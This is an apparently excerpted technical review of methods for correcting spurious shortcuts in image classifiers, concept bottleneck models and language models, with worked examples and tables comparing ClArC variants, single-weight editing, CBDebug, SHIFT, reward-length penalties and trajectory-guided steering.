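| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

The combined condition left VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 as reliant on the box as before. After projection, VGG16 probably predicted class 1 for every image, so the images that the class condition selected as class 1 remained in class 1. With the artifact condition alone, VGG16 correctly classified even fewer of the images with a box.

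Projection probably made ResNet18 assign every bird to class 0. If so, R-ClArC replaced the rule "a box means class 1" with "a box means class 0". The correction looks like a clear success because the new rule works on this test set, where every bird with a box belongs to class 0. The model would probably misclassify a class 1 bird with a box.

For the skin lesions, Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test image. The table shows accuracy in percent on these images:

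| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The class condition helped all three networks, by 8 to 28 points. The combined condition barely changed ResNet18. On VGG16, correcting every image was more accurate than any reactive version, as expected when every image contains the artifact.

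P-ClArC loses its lead on VGG16 when the methods are compared by F1 score, averaging 24.3% over the eight classes against 32.1% for the class condition. For each class, the F1 score combines the share of that class's images that the model identifies and the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Accuracy rewards a model for favoring the most common class. EfficientNet-B0 under P-ClArC had an accuracy of 51.7% and an F1 score of 8.5%, the same scores a model would get by giving every lesion the same diagnosis.

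Reactive correction could also lower accuracy on images with real artifacts. For EfficientNet-B0, the combined condition reduced it from 83.9% to 58.9%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 images, but even then the drop would mean 14 more errors.

### Missed corrections and false alarms

If a detector misses an artifact, the network keeps its original, biased prediction. VGG16's reflection detector was right on 93.4% of held-out images. Every image in the reflection test contained a reflection, so with a detector this accurate, the artifact condition should have come close to P-ClArC's accuracy of 56.8%, but it reached only 27.6%.

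We can roughly estimate how often the detector worked. Suppose that detected images had P-ClArC's accuracy and missed ones had the uncorrected accuracy of 20.1%. The share of detected images would then be

(27.6 − 20.1) / (56.8 − 20.1) ≈ 20%

The true share could be quite different, because the detected images may have been unusual and P-ClArC also suppressed the other two artifacts. But the detector must have missed many reflections, possibly because it had learned from real reflections and the test used pasted ones.

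A detector can also have high overall accuracy while missing many artifacts. If one in six held-out images contains the artifact, a detector that misses 40% of the artifacts and raises no false alarms still classifies 93% of the images correctly.

False alarms add up when there are many artifacts. If each of ten detectors wrongly fires on 5% of clean images, independently of the others, about 40% of clean images (1 − 0.95¹⁰) receive at least one unnecessary projection. On the ten-class bird dataset, using the artifact condition alone lowered VGG16's accuracy on clean images by about four percentage points. Adding the class condition prevented this loss.

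The combined condition therefore has the fewest false alarms, but it misses an artifact whenever either check fails to detect it. The better choice depends on how common the artifact is in use and how harmful a biased prediction would be.

### Making the CAVs orthogonal

A better CAV would reduce the damage on every input, including those that a reactive method selects. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the CAVs of many concepts together and push them towards right angles. Their loss is

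pattern-CAV loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's CAV, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs of CAVs. I is the identity matrix. The second term adds up the squared cosines between different concepts' CAVs and is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. An optional weight β makes the penalty larger for chosen pairs. The network stays unchanged.

Right angles help because of how projection works. If u is the CAV of a concept to protect and v is the artifact's CAV, the protected concept's score after projection is

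u · a′ = u · a − (u · v)(v · (a − z))

When u · v = 0, this is the same as before.

In the toy classifier, a correlation of 0.8 with the bird tilted the background's pattern-CAV to (0.8, 1). The bird's pattern-CAV tilts to (1, 0.8) for the same reason, so the two are only 13° apart. If the penalty turns both by the same amount until they are at right angles, the background's becomes (0, 1) and the bird's becomes (1, 0), which are the correct directions.

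Orthogonality can also introduce an error. In the earlier example of entanglement inside the network, the true directions were (0.8, 0.6) for the bird and (0, 1) for the background. They are 53° apart, so making them orthogonal turns each about 18° away from the truth. With the head weights (0.5, 2), the results are:

| Direction projected out | Bird's contribution | Background's contribution |
|---|---|---|
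| None | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| True background direction | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonalized direction | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Projecting out the orthogonalized CAV preserves much more of the bird signal but leaves some of the shortcut. This may be a good tradeoff, because the bird signal then outweighs the background by 0.70, compared with 0.40 after projecting out the true direction.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the loss on the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA and on the body parts of cartoon birds. After 300 epochs, the CAVs were at or near right angles to each other on both VGG16 and ResNet18. The average AUC, which measures how well each CAV detects its concept, fell only slightly, but individual concepts varied more. On VGG16, "pale skin" became easier to detect and "young" became harder.

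On VGG16 with CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave the best combination of orthogonality and detection. Much larger values sharply reduced the AUC, because the penalty then favors any set of orthogonal directions, whether or not they represent the concepts. Good detection is also weak evidence that a direction is correct, as the tests of filter-CAVs showed.

Their test of collateral damage provides more direct evidence. They put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the timestamped portraits and 10% of the rest, so that the two artifacts' CAVs would overlap. They then trained a VGG16 to recognize blond hair and corrected it for the timestamp with P-ClArC, using either ordinary or orthogonalized pattern-CAVs. The orthogonalized CAVs covered all 42 concepts, with α = 1 and β = 100.

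The uncorrected network performed poorly when every test image had a timestamp. Projection with the ordinary CAV helped slightly on those images but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With the orthogonalized CAV, the network did well on both test sets. Heatmaps of the ordinary CAV also highlighted the white boxes, while those of the orthogonalized CAV focused on the timestamp.

This is good evidence that orthogonalization can prevent damage from a tilted CAV. But the ordinary CAV was a weak baseline if it came from all the portraits, as the described procedure suggests, because the timestamp was also strongly correlated with blond hair. A CAV from blond portraits alone might have avoided much of the damage.

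The method's main drawback is that it needs labels for every concept it should protect. CelebA already had labels for 40 concepts. A hospital with labels only for rulers and band-aids could separate those two directions from each other, but not from the direction for a mole's ragged edge.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, limit the damage by changing only one weight for each class they correct. They treat the spurious feature as if it were a class of its own, such as "water":

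1. Copy the network and replace its last layer with one that predicts the spurious feature. Train only this layer.
2. Score each connection in the copy's last layer by how much it contributes to recognizing the feature. The score multiplies the activations and loss gradients that the connection receives from images with the feature. It also favors connections whose activations are concentrated in few classes.
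3. Find the connection with the highest score, and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

If w is the old weight and |w|² is the sum of the squares of all the weights leading to the same output, the new weight is

r × [−(|w|² − w² + 1) / w] + (1 − r) × w

The neutralization rate r runs from 0 (no change) to 1. At r = 1, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one.

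One weight can be enough because it can become negative and cancel the feature's influence through other activations. Suppose that a core feature has a weight of 1 and that the background appears in two activations, each also with a weight of 1. The formula in square brackets gives −(3 − 1 + 1)/1 = −3, so editing the last weight has these effects:

| r | Weights | Total weight of the background | Groups classified correctly |
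|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | Birds on their usual background |
| 0.5 | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | All four |
| 1 | (1, 1, −3) | −2 | Birds on an unusual background |

At r = 1, the classifier relies on the background as much as before, but in the opposite direction. Hakemi and colleagues observed a similar reversal on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs photographed with different objects. Dogs were the worst-performing group at first, cats became the worst at a higher r, and still higher values ruined the model.

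The method searches for the best rate, r, and rejects a value if it gives another group the lowest accuracy or lowers average accuracy too much to justify the gain. The best rates were about 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. The paper presents the method as needing no group labels, but the search requires accuracy by group, so a developer would need some images with group labels.

The edit performed about as well as methods that retrain much more of the network. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50:

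| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.3 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Single-weight editing | 93.2 | 84.9 | 78.3 |

The edit's lead over last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is within the reported variation between runs. On CelebA, the edit did worse than several other methods, including one that reached 91.0%. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points on Waterbirds and 6 on CelebA. Part of this drop is expected when a model loses the shortcut, but it isn't clear from these figures how much is overcorrection. On ViT-B/16, a larger network, the edit raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 89.3% to 93.6% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

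Like a gradient penalty on a single class's score, the edit affects only one class's output, so other classes can still use the concept. The adjustable rate also guards against correcting too strongly. Entanglement remains a problem because the chosen activation may also encode a core feature. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish odd from even digits, then tried to remove its ability to classify each digit in turn. This worked for every digit except 3, which they suspect shares nearly all its features with 8. They also suggest that CelebA was harder than the other datasets because its spurious and core features are more intertwined.

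The extra training takes little compute because it involves only the last layer. It needs images labelled for the spurious feature, but these can come from another dataset. Hakemi and colleagues used 16,788 images of backgrounds and cut-out birds for Waterbirds, while 749 images were enough for MetaShift.

### Choosing where to edit

The methods described so far correct the network at a layer the developer picks in advance. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of edit had very different effects at different layers of a ResNet-18. Their method chooses the layer automatically.

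It needs pairs of images, one with the artifact and one from which someone has removed it. The edit makes a layer respond to the image with the artifact as it already responds to the cleaned one. If the layer turns an input k into the output Wk, let k* be its input from the image with the artifact and v* its output for the cleaned image. The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over many inputs, and Λ is the list of numbers that brings W′k* as close as possible to v*. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same vector, so the method is called rank-one editing.

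The factor C⁻¹ protects features that are common in the data. Suppose that the layer passes on its two inputs unchanged, that the cleaned image gives (1, 0), and that adding the artifact gives (1, 1). The edit has to turn (1, 1) into (1, 0). Without C, the smallest suitable change also turns the clean input (1, 0) into (1, −0.5). If the data contain much more of the core feature, with

C = [9 0; 0 1]

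the edit turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.1) and still corrects the artifact completely. The weights for the core feature change less because more of the data depend on them.

The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. For a pair of images, divide the difference between the two predictions among the activations of each layer. The shares in every layer add up to the same total, so the layers are comparable.
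2. Weight these shares by the direction in which an edit would change each layer, and choose the layer with the largest result.
3. Edit that layer, then measure the remaining difference between the predictions and the loss in overall accuracy.
4. Keep the edit if the accuracy loss is within a set budget, and repeat until the two predictions are close enough.

Yang and colleagues added patterns to images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and in ImageNet. They also used skin lesions, where some benign images contained colored patches. Each cell shows overall accuracy, then accuracy on the affected class without and with the artifact. The last two numbers should be equal, and the first two should stay high:

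| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 94.0 / 94.4 / 100.0 | 69.0 / 81.3 / 91.7 | 79.0 / 61.5 / 87.5 |
| P-ClArC | 88.3 / 16.9 / 17.1 | 66.8 / 8.3 / 10.9 | not tested |
| A-ClArC | 92.4 / 76.8 / 79.3 | 67.0 / 75.7 / 82.3 | 79.5 / 54.5 / 59.5 |
| Rectification | 94.0 / 94.3 / 94.4 | 68.9 / 81.3 / 83.3 | 80.0 / 61.0 / 62.5 |

Rectification nearly closed the gap between images with and without the artifact while preserving accuracy on both the class and the whole dataset. It used 20 cleaned images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 10 on the skin lesions. With one cleaned image on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 1.9 points.

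Most of the benefit came from making the edit rather than from choosing which layer to edit. When Yang and colleagues edited only the final layer, the gap on skin lesions fell from 26 points to 4.5, and choosing the layer automatically reduced it to 1.5.

The comparison with the ClArC methods is less conclusive. P-ClArC and A-ClArC also had only 20 cleaned images, which is very few for estimating a direction among hundreds of activations. The comparison leaves out RR-ClArC, which generally preserved clean accuracy better than P-ClArC. On ImageNet, the percentages are consistent with a class of 48 test images, so the remaining two-point gap would be a single image.

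Rectification doesn't need a separate CAV, so it avoids the errors of estimating one from unmatched images. It also reduces the damage from a poorly chosen layer. But someone has to remove the artifact from a few images without changing anything else. In the lesion images, Yang and colleagues covered the colored patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image. Removing traces that spread over a whole X-ray would be much harder.

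The accuracy budget limits only the loss in overall accuracy. On ImageNet, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on the affected class from 81.3% to 8.3%, but overall accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, so a budget of 3 points would have allowed the correction. A developer could prevent this by setting a separate budget for each class.

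## Corrections in concept bottleneck models and language models

The corrections described so far start from an ordinary network, where someone has to find the spurious concept before removing it. A concept bottleneck model has a list of named concepts built in. A concept extractor φ computes one score per concept for an input x, and a simple inference layer h, usually linear, turns the scores into a label:

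prediction = h(φ(x))

A bird classifier of this kind might score "hooked beak", "beach" and "lake" and multiply each score by a weight. A user who sees a large weight on "lake" can delete the concept by setting that weight to zero.

### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

Suppose "lake" predicts the training labels so well that the model gives it nearly all the weight and gives "hooked beak" and "beach" almost none. If the developer deletes "lake", the classifier's output barely changes with its input. If the developer then retrains the weights on the same biased data, the model can come to rely on "beach" instead, because "beach" also correlates with the label.

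Deleting every background concept may not help either, because a concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. For example, the score for "webbed feet" might be slightly higher for any bird on water, whatever its feet look like.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, observed other background concepts replacing removed ones on Waterbirds. One model's most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After users removed the background concepts and ordinary training resumed, "bamboo" appeared among the top five concepts for landbirds and "water" among the top five for waterbirds.

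### Removal and retraining with CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to rebalance the training data:

1. **Remove.** A user looks through the concepts and marks the spurious ones, which the developer deletes.
2. **Label.** The original concept extractor scores every training image for the deleted concepts. These scores v stand in for the group labels that a developer usually lacks.
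3. **Reweight.** The developer pairs each image's scores with its class y, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes. A classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a pair comes from the shuffled set. Each image gets the weight u = η/(1 − η).
4. **Augment.** Images with low weights have a high chance of receiving a piece of a deleted concept, such as a patch of bamboo. Their labels stay the same.
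5. **Retrain.** The model trains on the augmented images, with each image's loss multiplied by its weight.

Shuffling the classes breaks any link between class and background. With an ideal classifier, u is therefore the frequency a pair would have if class and background were independent, divided by its actual frequency. If the scores identified the background perfectly, the Waterbirds training set would get these values:

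| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight | Chance of augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 | 93% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 | 44% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 | 100% |

After weighting, land backgrounds make up 74% of each class, so the background no longer predicts the class. But the 56 waterbirds on land now carry 17% of the total weight, up from 1%, which can make training unstable. Augmentation adds variety where there are plenty of images. CBDebug calculates the last column by subtracting each weight from the largest one, rescaling the results to run from 0 to 1, and squaring them.

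### What CBDebug gained and lost

Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net learns its own concepts and presents each as a set of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses a list of words and takes its scores from CLIP. Six computer science students marked spurious concepts for both models on Waterbirds and on MetaShift's cats and dogs, where the spurious feature was an indoor or outdoor scene. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent:

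| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 / 71.9 | 80.9 / 52.4 | 63.5 / 25.8 | 92.9 / 84.5 |
| Removal only | 92.6 / 74.4 | 81.4 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 13.9 | 89.0 / 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 92.4 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 53.3 | 66.9 / 33.2 | 93.1 / 84.4 |
| Removal, reweighting only | 93.2 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 56.1 | 80.0 / 55.6 | 93.1 / 87.3 |
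| CBDebug | 93.7 / 79.4 | 82.3 / 57.3 | 73.6 / 51.9 | 93.4 / 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net used roughly 100 to 200, while Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 and had probably neglected core concepts in favor of the background.

The paper's reported gain of "up to 26%" is a rise of 26.1 percentage points in worst-group accuracy for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. Average accuracy also rose, so this correction shows no sign of overcorrection. But worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions, and reweighting without augmentation did at least as well. The two users who marked the same Post-hoc CBM agreed on only about half of the concepts, compared with 98% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds.

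CBDebug's clearest loss of average accuracy came on CelebA's blond-hair task, where the person's sex was the spurious feature. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than a person, marked the concepts for removal. CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered its average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Ordinary retraining after removal raised average accuracy to 79.9% but raised worst-group accuracy to only 22.2%. These figures don't show how much of the 7.5-point drop is the expected result of losing a shortcut and how much is overcorrection.

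The test was also easier than a real search, because Enouen and Galhotra had put spurious candidates into Post-hoc CBM's list and told the users to look for them. CBDebug treats a marked concept as spurious for every class, so it can't remove stripes as evidence for horses while keeping them as evidence for zebras.

### Favoring trusted concepts with the EYE penalty

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut may still know some core features. A bottleneck limited to those features would avoid the shortcut, but it would also ignore any unnamed core features. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022), Wang, Jabbour and colleagues let the model use both named and unnamed features, but penalize reliance on the unnamed ones more heavily.

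Their model adds two parts. One applies weights θc to the known concepts, and the other applies weights θx to the features of an ordinary network, which may contain unnamed core features as well as shortcuts. Training minimizes the task loss plus λJ, where J is the EYE penalty:

J = |θx|₁ + √(|θx|₁² + |θc|₂²)

Here |θx|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the ordinary features, and |θc|₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. The ordinary features count in both terms, so relying on them increases the penalty more.

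Suppose that the correct answer is C + U, where C is a known concept and U is an unnamed core feature. In the training data, a shortcut S always equals C. Every prediction of the form

(1 − t)C + U + tS

is then perfect on the training data, whatever t is. Minimizing the sum of squared weights would choose t = 0.5, which splits the weight equally between the concept and the shortcut. The EYE penalty gives a different result:

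| t | Weights (C, U, S) | EYE penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 3.08 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 4.00 |

The penalty is lowest when the model does not use the shortcut. The model keeps using U because no known concept can replace it and dropping it would raise the task loss.

Wang and colleagues use the largest λ at which accuracy on biased validation data is not significantly worse than a standard model's. This preserves useful features, but also any shortcut that predicts the label better than the known concepts do. The method therefore assumes that the shortcut adds no predictive information once the known concepts are available. It also assumes that the concept scores don't depend on the shortcut.

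Wang and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They added noise to the images at a level that depended on the species' concepts. In the biased test, the noise level still depended on the species, so relying on it helped the model classify images. The clean test had no added noise.

| Model | Biased test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
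| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Both sources, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Both sources, EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

A model that used only the known concepts scored 2.4 points lower on clean images than one trained with the EYE penalty. These images had no noise, so the drop was a loss of valid ability. A model given the known concepts without a penalty kept much of its reliance on the shortcut.

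In a harder test, models had to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The known concepts were 2,048 features from a network trained to recognize an enlarged heart, a related condition. Sex still added information beyond these concepts, so one assumption did not hold. Every method did much worse when Wang and colleagues reversed the correlation between sex and diagnosis, but the EYE penalty outperformed the alternatives across the range they tested.

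### When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

A bottleneck model also lets an expert correct individual scores. If the model misses a lesion, for example, a radiologist can set "lesion" to its true value and recompute the diagnosis. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a score in this way can make the prediction much worse.

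Their result concerns models with a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that carries information that the named concepts leave out. The inference layer may learn to interpret this channel together with the predicted concepts, including those predicted incorrectly.

The proof uses a named concept C and an unnamed feature U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The model predicts C as Ĉ, which is wrong with probability p. Its residual channel contains Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they match. The model can recover U by computing Ĉ XOR Z, so its output is

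Ĉ + b(Ĉ XOR Z)

Let b = 3 and let C and U both be 1, so that the correct answer is 4. If the model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, the residual channel contains Z = 1:

| | Concept | Residual | Recovered U | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The expert entered the right value, but the residual channel still held a code based on the wrong one. Correcting C for every input raises the average squared error from p to b²p, or from 0.1 to 0.9 when p = 0.1 and b = 3.

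Earlier work proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. First, the residual channel contains the task information that the concepts lack. Second, information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. The example meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first as p shrinks, but a large enough b can still make the damage arbitrarily large.

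The same example shows how deleting a concept could cause overcorrection. Suppose C is spurious, U is a core feature, and a developer fixes the concept's score at 0. The model then takes Z as the value of U, which is wrong whenever Ĉ was 1, or half the time. This makes the core feature useless to the model, even though the developer never changed the residual channel.

The effects were smaller in real models. Verghese and colleagues trained models on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In ordinary models, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In models trained to do well after all 50 corrections, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections.

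They therefore added a training loss for harmful steps. It takes a set of corrected concepts S, corrects one more concept i, and penalizes any increase in the task loss ℓ:

max(0, ℓ(S and i corrected) − ℓ(S corrected))

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Any increase in average loss above 10⁻⁸ counted as harmful, so the percentages make the effects seem more serious than they were. Harm was greater when the 50 concepts explained less of the difference between species, as expected if the model then relied more on the residual channel.

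### Finding concepts in language models

Language models rarely come with a list of concepts, and their spurious features are harder to isolate than a timestamp. Information about a person's gender, for instance, can come from names, pronouns and many other words. INLP and LEACE can remove such information, but both need examples labelled for the concept.

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

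x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a unit vector called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the dictionary does not reproduce. Training minimizes the squared length of ε(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the |fᵢ(x)|. The penalty keeps most of the fᵢ(x) at zero for any one input. After training, a person names a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

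Removing a feature in this way can do less damage than projecting out its direction. Take the earlier example of entanglement, where the bird's direction was (0.8, 0.6) and the background's was (0, 1). A waterbird on water has the activations

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 1.6)

Projecting out (0, 1) removes part of the bird's representation, leaving (0.8, 0). A sparse autoencoder that had learned both directions could set only the background's coefficient to zero, leaving the bird's vector, (0.8, 0.6), intact. This works only if the dictionary divides the activations correctly. If one feature responds to both birds and water, removing it harms the representation of both.

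### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to correct a text classifier. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model.
2. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's output.
3. Show the most influential features to a person, who marks those that are irrelevant to the task.
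4. Remove the marked features from the model's activations.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier.

The effect of a feature in step 2 is the change in the output m when its coefficient is set to zero. Testing thousands of features individually would take too long, so a gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

effect ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

In the toy bird classifier, the spurious number has a weight of 2, so removing it from a bird on water lowers the score by 2. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of removing a feature more accurately by averaging the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

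Ranking the features keeps the person's work manageable. In separate grammar tests, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the language model's behavior, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Human raters also found the features much easier to interpret than neurons.

SHIFT's main test was to distinguish professors from nurses when gender predicted the profession perfectly in the training data. Reweighting can't help here because the training data contain no exceptions to give more weight. A person can still recognize that a feature is irrelevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a feature that detects feminine pronouns.

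Marks and colleagues tested the classifiers on balanced data, where gender carried no information about profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
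| Oracle (reference) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. Removing the marked features fixed most of this, and retraining raised accuracy on the intended task to the oracle's level. Overall accuracy therefore shows no sign of overcorrection, although the worst group remained about 3 points behind. A best-case version that removed neurons instead of sparse features reached only 41.5% on the worst group.

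This evidence is strong, but it covers only one task and one small language model, Pythia-70M. The autoencoders also did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so a spurious concept could remain in the part that no feature describes. Larger models need their own autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to scaling.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes unwanted concepts earlier, by projecting out their directions while the language model is being trained. In the toy classifier, if projection holds the spurious number at zero during training, its weight has no effect on the loss, so training does not increase it. A weight that is already large would not shrink either, so the method is better suited to preventing a new shortcut than to removing an existing one.

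### Reward models and the movement of a bias

Developers often train language models to produce responses that a second model, called a reward model, predicts people would rate highly. Reward models commonly favor long answers, so developers correct for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this correction can strengthen another bias, much as correcting one shortcut in an image classifier can increase its reliance on another.

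An idealized calculation shows how. Suppose that the reward is length + confidence and that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Let both features have a normal distribution with variance 1. The standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original model, then moves the average of each feature by its own weight plus −0.5 times the other feature's weight (with the penalty's strength set to 1):

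| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The length bias had been limiting the increase in confidence, so removing the reward for length doubles that increase, even though the reward for confidence stays the same.

Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a length penalty:

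corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, an answer of 300 tokens (the short pieces of text that the model processes) loses 12 points. Four models were trained at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the models express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Short answers leave less room for reasoning and qualifications, so part of the effect may come directly from brevity.

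Their classification separates this problem from overcorrection. It depends on how the true quality of the responses changes and on whether the model's other biases shift:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No benefit | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

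Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response in it is known. The language model produces different responses after training, and the biases may behave differently on them. Developers can distinguish the three outcomes by measuring several biases on those new responses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to establish success.

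The length penalty counts tokens and doesn't use a concept direction. But some published corrections, which the proof also covers, fit a linear probe for a bias and subtract its contribution from the reward. This is close to projecting out a CAV.

### Correcting clinical documents one at a time

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) presents a method that determines separately for each document whether to apply a correction, much as reactive correction does for each image. But this method needs neither a CAV nor knowledge of the spurious feature.

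Sakib and colleagues had LLaMA 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, read hospital discharge summaries and answer whether the patient had a given disease. They used 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swapping a single gender word changed the model's answer in 9.7% of documents for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

The method looks at how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of each inner layer and computes the margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It then compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first seems to settle on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

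| Early and final margins | Action |
|---|---|
| Same sign, and the margin grew by more than a threshold τ | Push towards the preferred answer |
| Both favor "yes", without that growth | Push towards "no" |
| Both favor "no", without that growth | Leave unchanged |
| Opposite signs | Leave unchanged |

A push changes the margin by 2α times the early margin, where α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, suppose the margin is +2.0 early and +2.2 at the end. It has grown by only 0.2, so the correction subtracts 2.0 and leaves a margin of +0.2. If the final margin were +4.0, the correction would add 2.0. Pushing towards the answer that the model's layers already favour can fix an error because the model sometimes generates a different answer.

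The method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct answers. Because there were originally far more correct answers than errors, these rates imply that it corrected roughly 390 errors and introduced roughly 190. Overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

Two methods that do use directions in activation space, CAA and FairSteer, gained less than the new method. CAA adds the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts, a direction similar to a pattern-CAV from paired images. FairSteer applies a correction only when a probe detects bias. On the same 70% of the documents, the net gains were 3 for CAA, 19 for FairSteer and 146 for the new method.

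Correcting only selected documents was essential. When Sakib and colleagues corrected every document, the share of correct "yes" answers that the correction made wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

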